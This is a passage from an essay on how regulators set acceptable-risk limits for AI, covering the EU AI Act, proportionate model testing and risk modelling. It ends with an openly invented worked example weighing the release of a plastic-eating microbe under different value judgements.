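Lawmakers rarely state an acceptable risk as a number, as recent rules on AI show. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, writes that every regulator who takes a risk-based approach has to define who or what is at risk and how much risk is tolerable. The European Union's AI Act does this partly by banning uses it classes as an "unacceptable risk", including social scoring and the use of AI to infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Legislators banned these uses because they thought such uses violate the Union's values. The Act does not set a probability of harm above which social scoring becomes intolerable.

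The Act treats the most advanced general-purpose models differently. Since August 2025, their providers have had to evaluate systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers to society. A code of practice published that year asks each company to define and justify its own criteria for acceptable risk. The companies therefore make a judgement that also concerns everyone who might be harmed, though a regulator can question it.

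*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) discusses how much testing the regulator may demand. European law requires that a measure serve its purpose, that no equally effective measure be less restrictive, and that its burden not clearly outweigh its benefit. Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with cheap tests. If a model can't exploit a software flaw even when given the relevant code, it is unlikely to find such flaws in real conditions, and the company can skip the expensive, realistic tests. If the model succeeds, the regulator can ask for more. They accept that deciding when to stop testing requires a "normative judgment". This is a judgement about how much evidence is enough, which Rudner thought must depend on values, and it is separate from the judgement about how much risk to accept.

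*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to make that second judgement explicit. Developers would model the ways their systems could cause harm, independent experts would check the models, and regulators would compare the results with limits chosen in advance. The paper leaves the limits to policymakers and says that such questions call for democratic deliberation.

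Choosing the limit before making the estimate stops the result from influencing it. Dar and colleagues calculated their bound on the collider's risk and then called it safe, whereas Kent's thresholds show how much stricter a limit other people might have chosen. But the usefulness of a limit also depends on the estimate it is compared with. A limit of 1 per cent for extinction from AI by 2100 would lie between the superforecasters' median and the AI experts', so whoever chose the forecasters would in effect decide whether the risk exceeded the limit. Fry doubts that anyone can calculate the probability of some harms from AI, which weakens the case for numerical limits. Fry also argues that official definitions of risk tend to favour the interests of dominant groups, which is a reason to let more people help set the limits.

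### A sample report

Suppose a company has engineered a microbe that eats plastic, and wants to release it into the ocean on 1 January 2030. Some biologists fear that it will evolve to destroy plankton, and eventually all the life that depends on them. A minister asks two teams to assess the danger. All the figures below are invented.

| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | The release leads to the death of every member of *Homo sapiens* before 1 January 2040 |
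| Probability | 1 in 100 million (first team) to 1 in 100,000 (second team) |
| Evidence | In five years of experiments in tanks, the microbe never attacked plankton; the teams disagree about how well tanks represent the ocean |
| Measure of loss | Deaths among the 8 billion people now alive, all counted equally: 80 to 80,000 expected deaths |
| Benefit | Cleaner seafood would certainly save 5,000 people |
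| Recommendation | Do not release the microbe |

The recommendation assumes the minister finds the two teams equally credible. The average of their estimates is about 1 in 200,000, which means 40,000 expected deaths, eight times the number of people the release would save. In the next table, that probability stays fixed and only the values change.

| Value judgement | Loss | Benefit | Recommendation |
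|---|---|---|---|
| Every present life counts equally | 40,000 | 5,000 | Do not release |
| Certain rescues count double | 40,000 | 10,000 | Do not release |
| Certain rescues count ten times | 40,000 | 50,000 | Release |
| 80 billion future people count as well | 440,000 | 5,000 | Do not release |
| No one should face a risk above one in a million a year | 1 in 2 million a year for each person | Not counted | Release |

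Counting future people strengthens the recommendation, so the minister doesn't have to settle whether they matter. But she has to decide whether to add up the risk across the whole population, because a policy that protects each person separately would allow the release. Giving extra weight to rescues that are certain changes the recommendation only if each counts for more than eight times its ordinary weight.

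She could also change her mind without changing her values. If she thought the second team's estimate had less than about a 6 per cent chance of being right, and otherwise trusted the first team's, the expected deaths would fall below 5,000 and she should allow the release. Someone who disagrees with her about that probability should argue about whether a tank is a good model of the ocean.
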